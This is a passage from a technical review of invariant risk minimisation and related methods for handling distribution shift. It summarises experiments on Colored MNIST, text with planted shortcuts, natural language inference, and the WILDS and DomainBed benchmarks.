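With $\alpha=0.9$, the method minimises the risk level that the model stays within in 90% of groups. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ minimises the median risk, and $\alpha=1$ minimises the worst-case risk. Since the true distribution of risks is unknown, the practical algorithm fits a smooth curve to the training risks, with a tail that extends beyond the largest of them. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the algorithm gives more weight to differences between groups, and under certain conditions it then selects a model with equal risk in every group, as V-REx does with a very large penalty weight.

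Many groups help here because they reveal the shape of the distribution, but Eastwood and colleagues' main convergence theorem also needs many examples in each group. The estimated quantile gets closer to the intended one as the number of groups grows, and the error in the risk at that quantile shrinks as the number of examples per group grows. More groups do not make up for too little data in each, because sampling noise still makes the measured risks look more spread out than they are. Eastwood and colleagues checked the method on a regression problem with 1,000 groups of 200,000 examples each, where this noise was negligible.

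Eastwood and colleagues also tested their method on two data sets with many natural groups. The first consists of wildlife photographs from 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. With $\alpha=0.9$, the average risk at the new cameras was 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ERM and 1.53 for IRM. The risk at the 90th percentile of cameras was 1.81, compared with 2.73 for ERM. The choice of $\alpha$ mattered, since $\alpha=0.25$ gave an average risk of 2.03. They caution that 48 test cameras may not be a representative sample.

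The second data set has 44,930 training groups of molecules, with an average of about 3.6 molecules per group. Quantile risk minimisation had an average risk between 0.052 and 0.054, about the same as ERM (0.051) and lower than IRM (0.073) and Group DRO (0.21). In the worst test group, the risk was 16.04 with ERM and 7.16 with quantile risk minimisation at $\alpha=0.99$. This reduction is weak evidence of better predictions for a whole family of molecules, because with so few molecules per group, the highest of 43,793 measured risks may reflect one or two unusual molecules.

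## Experiments with environments built to expose a shortcut

IRM succeeds most clearly in experiments whose designers plant a shortcut in the data and control how its strength differs between environments. Most of these experiments use two environments with thousands of examples each, which largely avoids the sampling noise that affects small groups.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The model has to predict these final labels. The researchers coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colours for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

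The order of these steps makes colour the better cue in training. Colour is based on the final label, errors included, so it agrees with that label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment. Shape doesn't depend on the label errors, so it agrees only 75% of the time. When the two cues conflict, colour is right in about 65% of cases, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data uses colour alone. In the test environment, that rule is right 10% of the time.

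| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (ideal) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone (ideal) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM's training accuracy was above 85%, the most that colour and shape allow, so the network must also have memorised some of the images. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher on the test. Its test accuracy was still six points below that of the greyscale model, which received no colour information.

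The penalty is easy to work out for a model that uses only colour. With logistic loss, the best such model for the pooled data outputs log-odds of $\pm\ln(0.85/0.15) = \pm1.73$. If colour agrees with the label with probability $a_e$ in environment $e$, the derivative at $w=1$ is

$$1.73\,(0.85 - a_e),$$

or $+0.087$ in the first environment and $-0.087$ in the second. The squares add up to 0.015. For shape the penalty is zero, but the total training loss is higher by 0.28. IRMv1 therefore prefers shape alone to colour alone once the penalty weight exceeds about 19. A network can also blend the two cues, and removing the last traces of colour takes a much larger weight, as in the three-variable example. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which arrived at a penalty weight of about 91,257. Each batch held 25,000 images, half the training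 data, so the penalty was much less noisy than it would be with ordinary small batches.

Colored MNIST shows that the penalty can remove a shortcut when environments differ only in the strength of that shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues built this difference into the data, so the result is not evidence that hospitals or website users differ in the same way. They also point out that a method that matches the distribution of features for each label could in principle do as well as IRM on this task, because the digits and the balance of labels are the same in every environment.

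Another weakness of the design is that it has only one test environment. A model that had learned the reverse of the training association between colour and label would score 90% there, above the 75% that shape allows. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) therefore uses 19 test environments, with the parameter that controls the colour correlation ranging from 0.05 to 0.95. It reports the average accuracy and the difference in accuracy between the best and worst environments, which would expose a model that relies on colour in either direction.

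### Varying the gap, the noise and the number of environments

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the gap in the rate of colour disagreement between the two training environments while keeping the average rate at 20%. With no gap, nothing in the data distinguishes colour from a genuine cue. IRM did better than ERM at any gap above zero, but it did better than guessing only once the gap reached about 5 percentage points. Its accuracy kept rising as the gap widened and came close to the 70.6% of a greyscale model.

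The failure at smaller gaps probably comes from the difficulty of training the network to find the invariant solution. Sampling noise in the colour cue does not seem to explain it. At a gap of 4 points, the derivative for a colour-only model would be $\pm0.028$, about eight times its standard error with 25,000 images per environment. The penalty weight of 10,000 was also large enough for the training objective to favour shape. The amount of data still matters in general. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied both the differences between environments and the sample size on coloured digits, and suggests that invariance methods are most brittle when both are small.

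Choe and colleagues also made the shape cue unstable by giving the environments different rates of label noise, with an average of 25%. The colour cue still had a gap of 10 points. With a noise gap of 5 points, IRM scored 70.4%, higher than the 66.2% it scored with no noise gap. At 10 points, where shape and colour were equally unstable, it scored about 50%. At larger gaps its accuracy fell towards ERM's, which suggests that it had switched to colour. IRM can tolerate a somewhat unstable feature, but only if the shortcut is more unstable. Natural groups such as hospitals do not guarantee this, since their labelling practices may vary as much as their scanners do.

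IRM beat ERM when Choe and colleagues weakened the colour cue, but not when they removed the label noise. When colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time on average, ERM still partly relied on it and scored 61.6%, while IRM scored 71.6%, the same as the greyscale model. With no label noise and colour at its original strength, ERM scored 92.7% and IRM 91.0%, even though IRM trained for 20 times as many steps as usual. The greyscale model scored 97.9%, so colour still lowered accuracy and IRM did not prevent it.

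Choe and colleagues suggest that shape was such a strong cue that the differences in colour had no noticeable effect. The theory of Ahuja and colleagues gives a more precise reason. When shape alone determines the label, IRM's constraint does not rule out models that also use colour. Much of IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST therefore depends on the label noise, which was added artificially and is absent from many real data sets.

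Choe and colleagues divided the 50,000 images among two, three, five or ten environments and spread the rate of colour disagreement evenly between 10% and 30%. IRM's test accuracy was 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. ERM's accuracy with two environments was 28.5%. IRM's slight decline may come from the spacing of the disagreement rates, as Choe and colleagues suggest. Extra environments fall between the fixed extremes, so the variance of the rate drops from 0.010 with two environments to 0.004 with ten.

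Using ten environments therefore neither helps IRM nor seriously harms it here, but each environment still had 5,000 images. When Lin and colleagues split the same kind of data into 1,024 groups of about 49 images each, IRM did no better than guessing. Together, the two experiments suggest that the groups' small size does more harm than their number, though neither experiment varied the size while keeping the number fixed.

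The number of classes had a larger effect. With one colour per class, IRM scored 67.6% with two classes, 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten, while ERM scored 19.6%, 41.0% and 39.2%. The greyscale model stayed near 72%. With more classes, IRM still scored well above ERM, but it recovered less of the accuracy that ERM lost to the shortcut.

Other versions of the task show that it matters how the environments differ. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each of two labels had two colours. In the first set of environments, each environment used only one colour per label. In the second set, each label's two colours were mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM with either set, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels share no colours, as the description suggests, each colour identifies its label with certainty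 in every training environment where it appears. The environments then differ in how common each colour is, but not in which label it indicates, so nothing in IRM's objective favours discarding colour.

IRM can also become less accurate when the training environments differ in more than the shortcut. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a version with mostly high digits in one training environment and mostly low digits in the other. Shape still agreed with the label 75% of the time in both, so the invariant solution was the same, but IRM's test accuracy dropped considerably when the share of the rarer digits fell from about 38% to 23%. The paper's explanation is that IRM could no longer learn a useful representation from environments with such different images. Natural groups usually differ in their mix of inputs too, so this version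 is probably closer to real data than the original.

### Shortcuts planted in text

The same design works for text. Choe and colleagues took 67,350 sentences and phrases labelled as positive or negative, flipped a quarter of the labels, and ended each text with a full stop or an exclamation mark that usually matched its label. As in Colored MNIST, the mark disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test. A simple model based on averaged word vectors scored 30.4% on the reversed test with ERM and 61.4% with IRM. The same model trained without the marks, but with the label noise, scored 61.5%. However, Choe and colleagues chose between training settings by comparing their lowest accuracy across three test sets, including the reversed one, and a practitioner would not have that information.

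In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in text classification. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, so ERM and IRM had the same parameters to adjust. Each experiment had two training environments of equal size and a test set that reversed the shortcut.

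They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated features.** The label determines an inserted word. In book reviews, for example, "moon" or "sun" appears before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matches the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never at test. A fifth of the training labels are wrong, which keeps the genuine signal from dominating.
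- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the recorded label and the inserted word. The word misreports the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, and always at test.
- **Selection bias.** The text stays as it was, but the choice of examples creates a correlation. For film descriptions, 70% or 90% of the training examples are long romances or short thrillers, while the test set contains only short romances and long thrillers.

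The three data sets were Amazon book reviews that readers had found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and descriptions of thrillers and romances. Each had about 87,000 to 128,000 texts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the reversed test sets.

| Shortcut | Book reviews (ERM, IRM) | News (ERM, IRM) | Films (ERM, IRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7, 67.2 | 41.7, 79.8 | 14.7, 72.8 |
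| Confounding | 50.1, 63.8 | 24.4, 69.9 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4, 72.1 | 75.6, 83.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the label generated the shortcut, ERM scored about 81% on data like the training set in all three tasks. The inserted word alone would give 80%, so ERM had evidently learned little else. The gains from IRM also held for film genres, where the label plausibly causes the text rather than the reverse. However, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in every environment. If thrillers were more common in one environment than in another, the same description would imply different probabilities in each, and no single classifier could be optimal in both.

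They then varied the gap between environments, as Choe and colleagues had done with colours. IRM began to improve on ERM when the gap was still very small, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. The gap IRM needed looks smaller here than for coloured digits, perhaps because a linear classifier on fixed features is easier to train than a whole network.

Label noise mainly hurt ERM. For book reviews with label-generated shortcuts, raising the noise from zero to 25% reduced ERM's accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM stayed at about 67%. On the news data, ERM beat IRM without added noise, scoring 80.7% against 73.3%, but with 25% noise ERM scored 30.9% and IRM 80.5%. A news article usually makes its topic clear, whereas the helpfulness of a review is partly a matter of opinion. The news result without added noise therefore resembles the result for digits without label noise, where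 the genuine signal was strong enough for ERM.

Grunenwald and colleagues set the penalty weight to 100 because it did best or nearly best on the reversed test data in most of the cases they tried, so the gains show what IRM can achieve when someone already knows the shift. The confounding results also look inconsistent. In discussing the search for a penalty weight, they describe IRM as consistently better than ERM, but in the results table ERM is ahead in all twelve confounding cases, usually by two to four points over the best IRM setting. ERM's scores there, between 74% and 88%, are also far above its confounding scores in the main experiment. The search averaged over different shortcut strengths, which may explain part of this, but the evidence that IRM helps is weaker for confounding than for the other two mechanisms.

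### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested cues that carry meaning of their own. The first test used *Bias in Bios*, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The model had to distinguish a profession more common among men, such as physician, from one more common among women, such as nurse. It could use gender as a shortcut, because names and pronouns reveal it. In the training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, while in the test set none did.

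Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and every pair improved. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five with the least similar ones. ERM relied less on gender when the text already separated the professions well. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, but that is still slightly worse than guessing.

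Gender and profession are naturally linked in these biographies, but Grunenwald and colleagues created the environments by resampling the data to get 99% and 80%. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender competitive with the text. In a supplementary task with six professions, tested only once, ERM scored 70.6% even when the link with gender was reversed, so the shortcut can matter much less when the professions are easier to tell apart. The experiment shows that IRM can remove a natural shortcut using artificial environments, but not that biographies from different websites or years would form environments that expose it.

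The second test used film reviews in which some actors' names had been replaced, usually with Morgan Freeman's in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. About 5% of the training reviews were altered this way. The new name matched the review's sentiment in all of the altered reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other. The test measured accuracy on unaltered reviews, reviews with a matching name and reviews with a misleading name.

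| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Overall | 73.9 | 70.4 |

The heavy penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its overall accuracy. Part of that loss occurred because the test includes reviews where the shortcut helps. But accuracy also fell by more than four points on unaltered reviews, so the penalty must have suppressed some genuine information about sentiment. With a penalty weight of 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than with ERM, but a misleading name still lowered the model's accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

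At a penalty weight of 100, misleading names lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, but the two names had opposite effects. Putting Freeman's name in negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler's name in positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The model seems to have treated both names as signs of a positive review. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names may have unequal associations in the pretrained model, so that the same penalty weight suppresses them at different rates.

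The best weight also depended on how common the cue was. When a quarter of the reviews contained one of the names, a weight of 50 gave an overall accuracy of 72.8%, against 71.7% for ERM, and reduced the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name from 29.1 points to 11.5. The biographies had needed a weight of 1,000. A practitioner who did not know the shortcut in advance could not run the test with misleading names, and so would have little basis for choosing among these values.

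### Natural language inference

The planted shortcuts above mostly dominate the training data. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov examined what happens as both the shortcut and the data become more realistic. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Data sets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. For example, hypotheses with negations often contradict the premise, and hypotheses that share many words with the premise often follow from it.

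The first experiment used a toy version in which each sentence was a single letter and an extra letter served as the shortcut. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% on a test where the shortcut was reversed. IRM scored 75.4% in training and 100% on the same test, as the theory predicts.

In the next experiment, they added a marker to each hypothesis in SNLI, a data set of about 549,000 real sentence pairs. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They trained all the layers of BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, and added no label noise. They also trained a reference model on the data without markers. When the marker was always wrong, the reference model scored 88.9%, IRM 83.5% and ERM 79.2%. IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost to the shortcut.

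The gain was small partly because the text alone allowed about 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the marker, so training with ERM favoured the text and left less room for improvement. In the experiments with the largest gains, the designers had added enough label noise to make the shortcut a better predictor than the genuine signal.

The last experiment used real sentences and the shortcuts already present in them. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model that was given only the suspected shortcut, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They called an example "bias aligned" if this model confidently gave the right label and "bias misaligned" if it confidently gave the wrong one. They then sampled examples so that 70% of the biased ones were aligned in one environment and 90% in the other.

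| Test examples | Hypothesis shortcut (ERM, IRM) | Word-overlap shortcut (ERM, IRM) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 84.5, 82.6 | 85.2, 83.8 |
| Bias aligned | 97.4, 91.4 | 96.7, 95.4 |
| Bias misaligned | 62.6, 65.1 | 62.7, 64.1 |

The first score column gives accuracy and the second gives the F1 score, which balances false positives against missed cases. On the misaligned examples, where the shortcut is misleading, IRM gained 2.5 points in one case and 1.5 in the other. The standard deviations for IRM across five runs were 2.3 and 3.9 points, so neither gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. IRM also lost one to two points on unbiased examples. The misaligned examples may be harder for any model, since annotators disagreed about them more often. Only three of the five annotators chose the majority label in 31% of them, compared with 11% of the aligned examples.

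These modest results came from a stricter procedure than in the other text studies. Dranker and colleagues chose when to stop training using the loss on held-out data that resembled the training environments, rather than on reversed data. They also trained the whole language model, which gives the network more ways to satisfy the IRM penalty without dropping the shortcut. Their study differs from the one by Grunenwald and colleagues in label noise, selection of settings and size of the trained network, so the comparison cannot show which difference accounts for the much smaller gains.

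Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the data one at a time:

- **Prevalence** is the share of examples that contain the shortcut at all. IRM improved as this share rose, and with the added markers it overtook ERM only at high prevalence. Examples without the shortcut contain no evidence that it is unstable, so they dilute the penalty.
- **Strength** is how reliably the shortcut predicts the label where it occurs. ERM became much worse on misaligned examples as strength increased. IRM held roughly steady with the added markers and declined more slowly than ERM with the natural shortcuts.
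- **Data size** mattered most for the natural shortcuts. ERM did better than IRM on small training sets, and for word overlap IRM came out ahead only at the largest size tested, about 150,000 examples.

Some IRM runs on the smaller natural data sets gave near-chance accuracy even in training, apparently because the network had collapsed to a constant output, for which the IRM penalty is zero. Practitioners can detect this failure without test data, but Dranker and colleagues found no reliable way to prevent it. A natural data set with many groups may combine several of these difficulties, because the shortcut may occur in only a fraction of the examples and each group may be small.

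This study contains no experiment with text genres as environments, although Grunenwald and colleagues say it also tried the natural genres of MNLI, a second inference data set with text from sources such as fiction and telephone conversations, and found little benefit. Even in the study's most natural setting, the environments came from a model trained to detect a shortcut that the researchers already knew about. The study therefore does not directly compare constructed environments with natural ones.

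Dranker and colleagues also tested whether the gains extend to other data, using HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to detect reliance on word overlap. On HANS, the models trained to resist that shortcut did no better with IRM than with ERM. In one part of HANS, every hypothesis uses only words from its premise but does not follow from it. ERM classified 0.4% of these pairs correctly and IRM 0.2%, so both almost always labelled the hypothesis as following from the premise. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the shortcut in HANS differs from the one that varied across their environments.

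## Benchmarks with naturally occurring groups

In the experiments above, researchers knew how the environments differed because they had created the differences themselves. The WILDS benchmark uses groups that already exist, such as wildlife cameras, hospitals, laboratory batches and online reviewers. Koh and colleagues included a data set only if ordinary training (ERM) did much worse under the shift than without it, so there was room for improvement on all of them. Their 2021 results are the main record of how IRM performs with many natural groups.

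IRM was trained on nine of the ten data sets. The tenth involves locating heads of wheat in photographs, and the penalty doesn't carry over easily to that kind of task. The table gives test scores, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Data set | Training groups | Metric | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 44,930 structural families | Average precision | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
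| Py150 (code completion) | 5,477 repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 0.2 |
| Amazon (star ratings) | 1,252 reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
| iWildCam (animal species) | 243 cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| RxRx1 (genetic treatments of cells) | 33 laboratory batches | Accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
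| PovertyMap (household wealth) | 13–14 countries | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| FMoW (land use) | 11 years | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 3 hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 4 types of comment | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |

Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, however rare. Average precision, used here across 128 laboratory tests, is higher when a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. For the Amazon dataset, the main description gives 5,008 training reviewers, but the detailed statistics give 1,252, which fits the total of 245,502 reviews at an average of 196 per reviewer.

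IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine data sets. On the molecule, code, animal and cell data sets, the gap is much larger than the variation between runs. The other gaps are less certain. On Camelyon17, for example, the gap of 6.1 points is less than twice its standard error, even with ten runs per method. The standard deviations for PovertyMap come from five different splits of the countries, so they mostly reflect how hard each split was.

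### More groups did not mean larger losses

IRM's losses did not grow with the number of groups. Its largest loss was on RxRx1, where it scored 73% below ERM with only 33 groups. It lost 5% with 5,477 repositories and 3% with 1,252 reviewers. If the number of groups caused the failure, IRM should have lost most on the molecules and least on the tumours.

The number of examples per group does not explain the pattern either. RxRx1 has about 1,200 images per batch. A typical camera in iWildCam has about 190 images, close to the average number of reviews per Amazon reviewer. Yet IRM scored half as high as ERM on iWildCam and almost as high as ERM on the Amazon reviews.

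A better match comes from dividing the examples in each group by the number of classes:

| Data set | Examples per group | Classes | Examples per class in each group | Share of ERM's score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 1,231 | 1,139 | 1.1 | 73% |
| iWildCam | 534 | 182 | 2.9 | 51% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 7.8 | 128 yes/no tests | 0.1 active molecules per test | 43% |
| Amazon | 196 | 5 | 39 | 3% |
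| FMoW | about 7,000 | 62 | about 110 | 7% |
| Camelyon17 | about 101,000 | 2 | about 50,000 | 9% |

IRM lost more than 40% of the score where groups had fewer than three examples per class, and less than 10% elsewhere. (The molecule families in the training set average 7.8 molecules because Koh and colleagues put the largest families there. The average across the whole data set is below four.) Choe and colleagues' results on coloured digits are consistent with this, since IRM recovered less of the lost accuracy as the number of classes rose.

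Py150 fits the pattern less well. Each repository has about 2,600 tokens of code from a large vocabulary, so many tokens must be rare within a repository, yet the drop in performance was small, possibly because the model was already trained on a large collection of code. The networks for RxRx1 and iWildCam were first trained on ordinary photographs, and the one for molecules started from scratch. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are so few data sets and they also differ in metric and type of network.

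Having more classes could also make the penalty noisier. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative for one example is the model's average class score, weighted by its predicted probabilities, minus the score of the true class. ERM identified 36% of treatments correctly in RxRx1 batches it had trained on. To give one class out of 1,139 a probability of 36%, a network must score it about 6.5 above the others, assuming the others' scores are equal. The derivative is then about −4.1 when the network is right and +2.3 when it is wrong. If the network is right 36% of the time, these average to zero, so the true penalty is zero, but the variance is 9.6. The variance for the shape cue in Colored MNIST is about 0.23.

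With eight images per group, the standard method splits them into two sets of four and multiplies the sets' averages. In this idealised RxRx1 model, that product has a standard deviation of 2.4, while the ordinary loss is only about 5.2. The errors cancel over many batches, but each training step follows a very noisy gradient. This calculation is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the noise in the actual runs.

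Differences in label frequency are another possible cause, as they would be for the film genres in the last section. Each wildlife camera has its own mix of species. If a blurry picture fits an impala and a duiker equally well, the probability that it shows an impala is 90% at a camera where impalas are nine times as common as duikers, and 10% where the ratio is reversed. The penalty then discourages the model from relying on the animal's appearance, which is the feature it should keep.

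Differences in label frequencies between groups may have hurt IRM on iWildCam, but they cannot explain its largest loss, which was on RxRx1. Almost every batch in RxRx1 contains one training image of each treatment, so label frequencies hardly differ between batches. However, the batches come from four types of human cell, and Koh and colleagues suggest that this variety is hard for methods that treat all groups alike.

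### Batches, penalty weights and underfitting

A batch cannot include thousands of groups, so Koh and colleagues built each batch by drawing a few groups at random and then, by default, eight examples from each. A batch of 16 camera images thus covered two of the 243 cameras. Amazon batches held only eight reviews and Py150 batches only six blocks of code, so neither could fit more than one group of eight examples.

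Drawing groups with equal probability also changes the part of IRM's loss other than the penalty. A camera with ten images counts as much as one with 8,000, whereas ERM gives every image equal weight. IRM may therefore perform worse than ERM partly because of the sampling rather than the penalty.

CORAL, another method in the benchmark, helps separate these two causes. It penalises differences between groups in the means and covariances of the learned features, and Koh and colleagues trained it on batches built the same way. It scored 32.8 on iWildCam and 28.4 on RxRx1, close to ERM on both. The sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main problem on these two datasets, and the IRM penalty is the more likely cause.

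On the molecules, CORAL scored 17.9, almost as low as IRM. The cause may be something the two methods share, such as the equal weighting of families or the difficulty of applying any penalty across tiny groups. On Py150, CORAL scored 65.9, a drop more than half as large as IRM's.

Koh and colleagues tried penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM. On at least seven of the nine data sets, the search selected 1, the lowest value, so a still lower weight might have done better. A weight of 1 would not have removed the shortcut in Colored MNIST, which required a weight above about 19. The right weight depends on the data, but the search found no evidence that a stronger penalty would have helped.

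IRM may have been at a disadvantage because Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM, reused them for the other methods, and then tuned only the penalty weight. A learning rate that suits ERM may not suit an objective with a noisy extra term, so better tuning might have reduced some of the losses in performance. However, CORAL did well on iWildCam and RxRx1 under the same restriction.

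For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect a flaw in the estimate of the penalty. The product of derivatives from two halves of a group's examples is unbiased only if the halves are independent. In a small group, any example that lands in one half is missing from the other, so a high average in one half makes a low average in the other more likely. For a group of $N$ examples, the expected product is

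$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 \hat g_2] = \bar g^2 - \frac{s^2}{N},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average derivative over the whole group and $s^2$ is the variance between examples. With 20 images and a variance of 10, the penalty comes out too low by 0.5 on average, so it can be negative. Training could then lower the objective by making the derivatives vary more within small groups, which does nothing for invariance.

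Some cameras have only a handful of images, so the effect could be real, but Koh and colleagues say it needs further investigation. The effect can't explain the failure on RxRx1, where the bias is only about 0.008, given 1,231 images per batch and a variance of 9.6.

IRM also did badly on groups it had trained on. At known cameras it scored 22.4, compared with 47.0 for ERM, and on known RxRx1 batches it scored 9.9%, compared with 35.9%. On the training molecules, its average precision was 15.9, compared with 36.1 for ERM. Since IRM also did no better than ERM on new groups, these results suggest that it had failed to learn the task.

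A small gap between known and new groups can also be misleading. On iWildCam, the score fell by 16.0 points from known to new cameras with ERM, but by only 7.3 with IRM. IRM's drop was smaller because its score at known cameras was already low.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, call this kind of failure training set underfitting. It can occur when the penalty is so strong compared with the classification loss that the network learns nothing useful. They distinguish it from three cases where the model works on the training groups but fails on new ones. The features may not separate the classes in the new groups. The features may separate the classes within each group, but in ways that no single classifier can handle. Or one classifier may work for every group, but training picks a different one.

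The largest source of error in their experiments varied with the method, the data set, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. On Camelyon17, making the features more alike across hospitals made them less useful at unseen hospitals. This result is about invariant features in general rather than IRM in particular, but it shows that reducing differences between groups can itself be harmful.

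### The gain on toxic comments

CivilComments is the only data set on which IRM beat ERM, and the gain has little to do with invariance. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, the toxic comments that mention it form one group and the non-toxic comments form another. The score is the lowest accuracy across these 16 groups. All 16 occur in the training data, so the task does not test performance on new groups.

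ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but did badly on toxic ones, which are a minority. For IRM, Koh and colleagues divided the training data into four groups, according to whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people. Their code sampled equally from all four groups, so the rare types appeared far more often than in ordinary training.

They also tried this balanced sampling without any penalty:

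| Method | Accuracy on the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% | 92.2% |
| Balanced sampling of the four groups | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| IRM with balanced sampling | 66.3% | 88.8% |
| Balanced sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO on the four groups | 70.0% | 89.9% |

Balanced sampling accounts for 10.2 of the 10.3 points that IRM gained. The remaining 0.1 is far smaller than the variation between runs, and IRM's penalty weight was again the lowest available. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no information about identities, worked better than IRM.

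### Choosing settings without test data

Koh and colleagues chose settings using a separate set of groups, such as 32 cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. This mimics the shift the model will face, but results on a single validation group can be a poor guide to test performance. In Camelyon17, IRM did slightly better than ERM at the validation hospital (86.2% vs 84.9%) but worse at the test hospital (64.2% vs 70.3%).

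*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* examines the choice of settings more directly. It introduces DomainBed, a testbed of seven image data sets with only a few domains each. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one domain, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every domain had been hidden once. They chose each algorithm's settings from 20 random combinations. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

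They compared three ways of picking the best of the 20 combinations:

- Training-domain validation uses held-out examples from the domains in the training set.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains the model several times, each time without one of the training domains, and measures accuracy on the missing one.
- Test-domain validation uses examples from the hidden domain. In practice nobody would have these, so it serves only to show what better selection might achieve.

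The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first for all seven data sets and then without Colored MNIST:

| Selection method | All seven (ERM, IRM) | Without Colored MNIST (ERM, IRM) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0, 66.0 | 69.5, 68.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8, 62.9 | 68.7, 67.3 |
| Test-domain | 68.9, 69.2 | 70.7, 69.0 |

IRM outscores ERM overall only with test-domain validation, and that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, averaged over the three colour settings. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM 52.0%. Colour is the better cue in training, so validation on the training environments favours models that rely on it.

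Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem. Colored MNIST has three environments, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare. A benchmark with hundreds of groups would avoid this difficulty because plenty would remain for training after a few were held out.

Excluding Colored MNIST, most of IRM's deficit relative to ERM comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2% with training-domain validation. On the remaining data sets, IRM and ERM were within about one point of each other. DomainNet has 345 classes, so this result fits the pattern in WILDS. But Group DRO scored even lower on DomainNet, at 33.7%, so the cause may not be specific to IRM.

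The testbed's version of ERM also outperformed the best published results on all four data sets where the paper compares them. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, beating the previous best of 84.5% from a specialised method. The paper attributes this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier studies that reported gains over ERM may therefore have used weak baselines.

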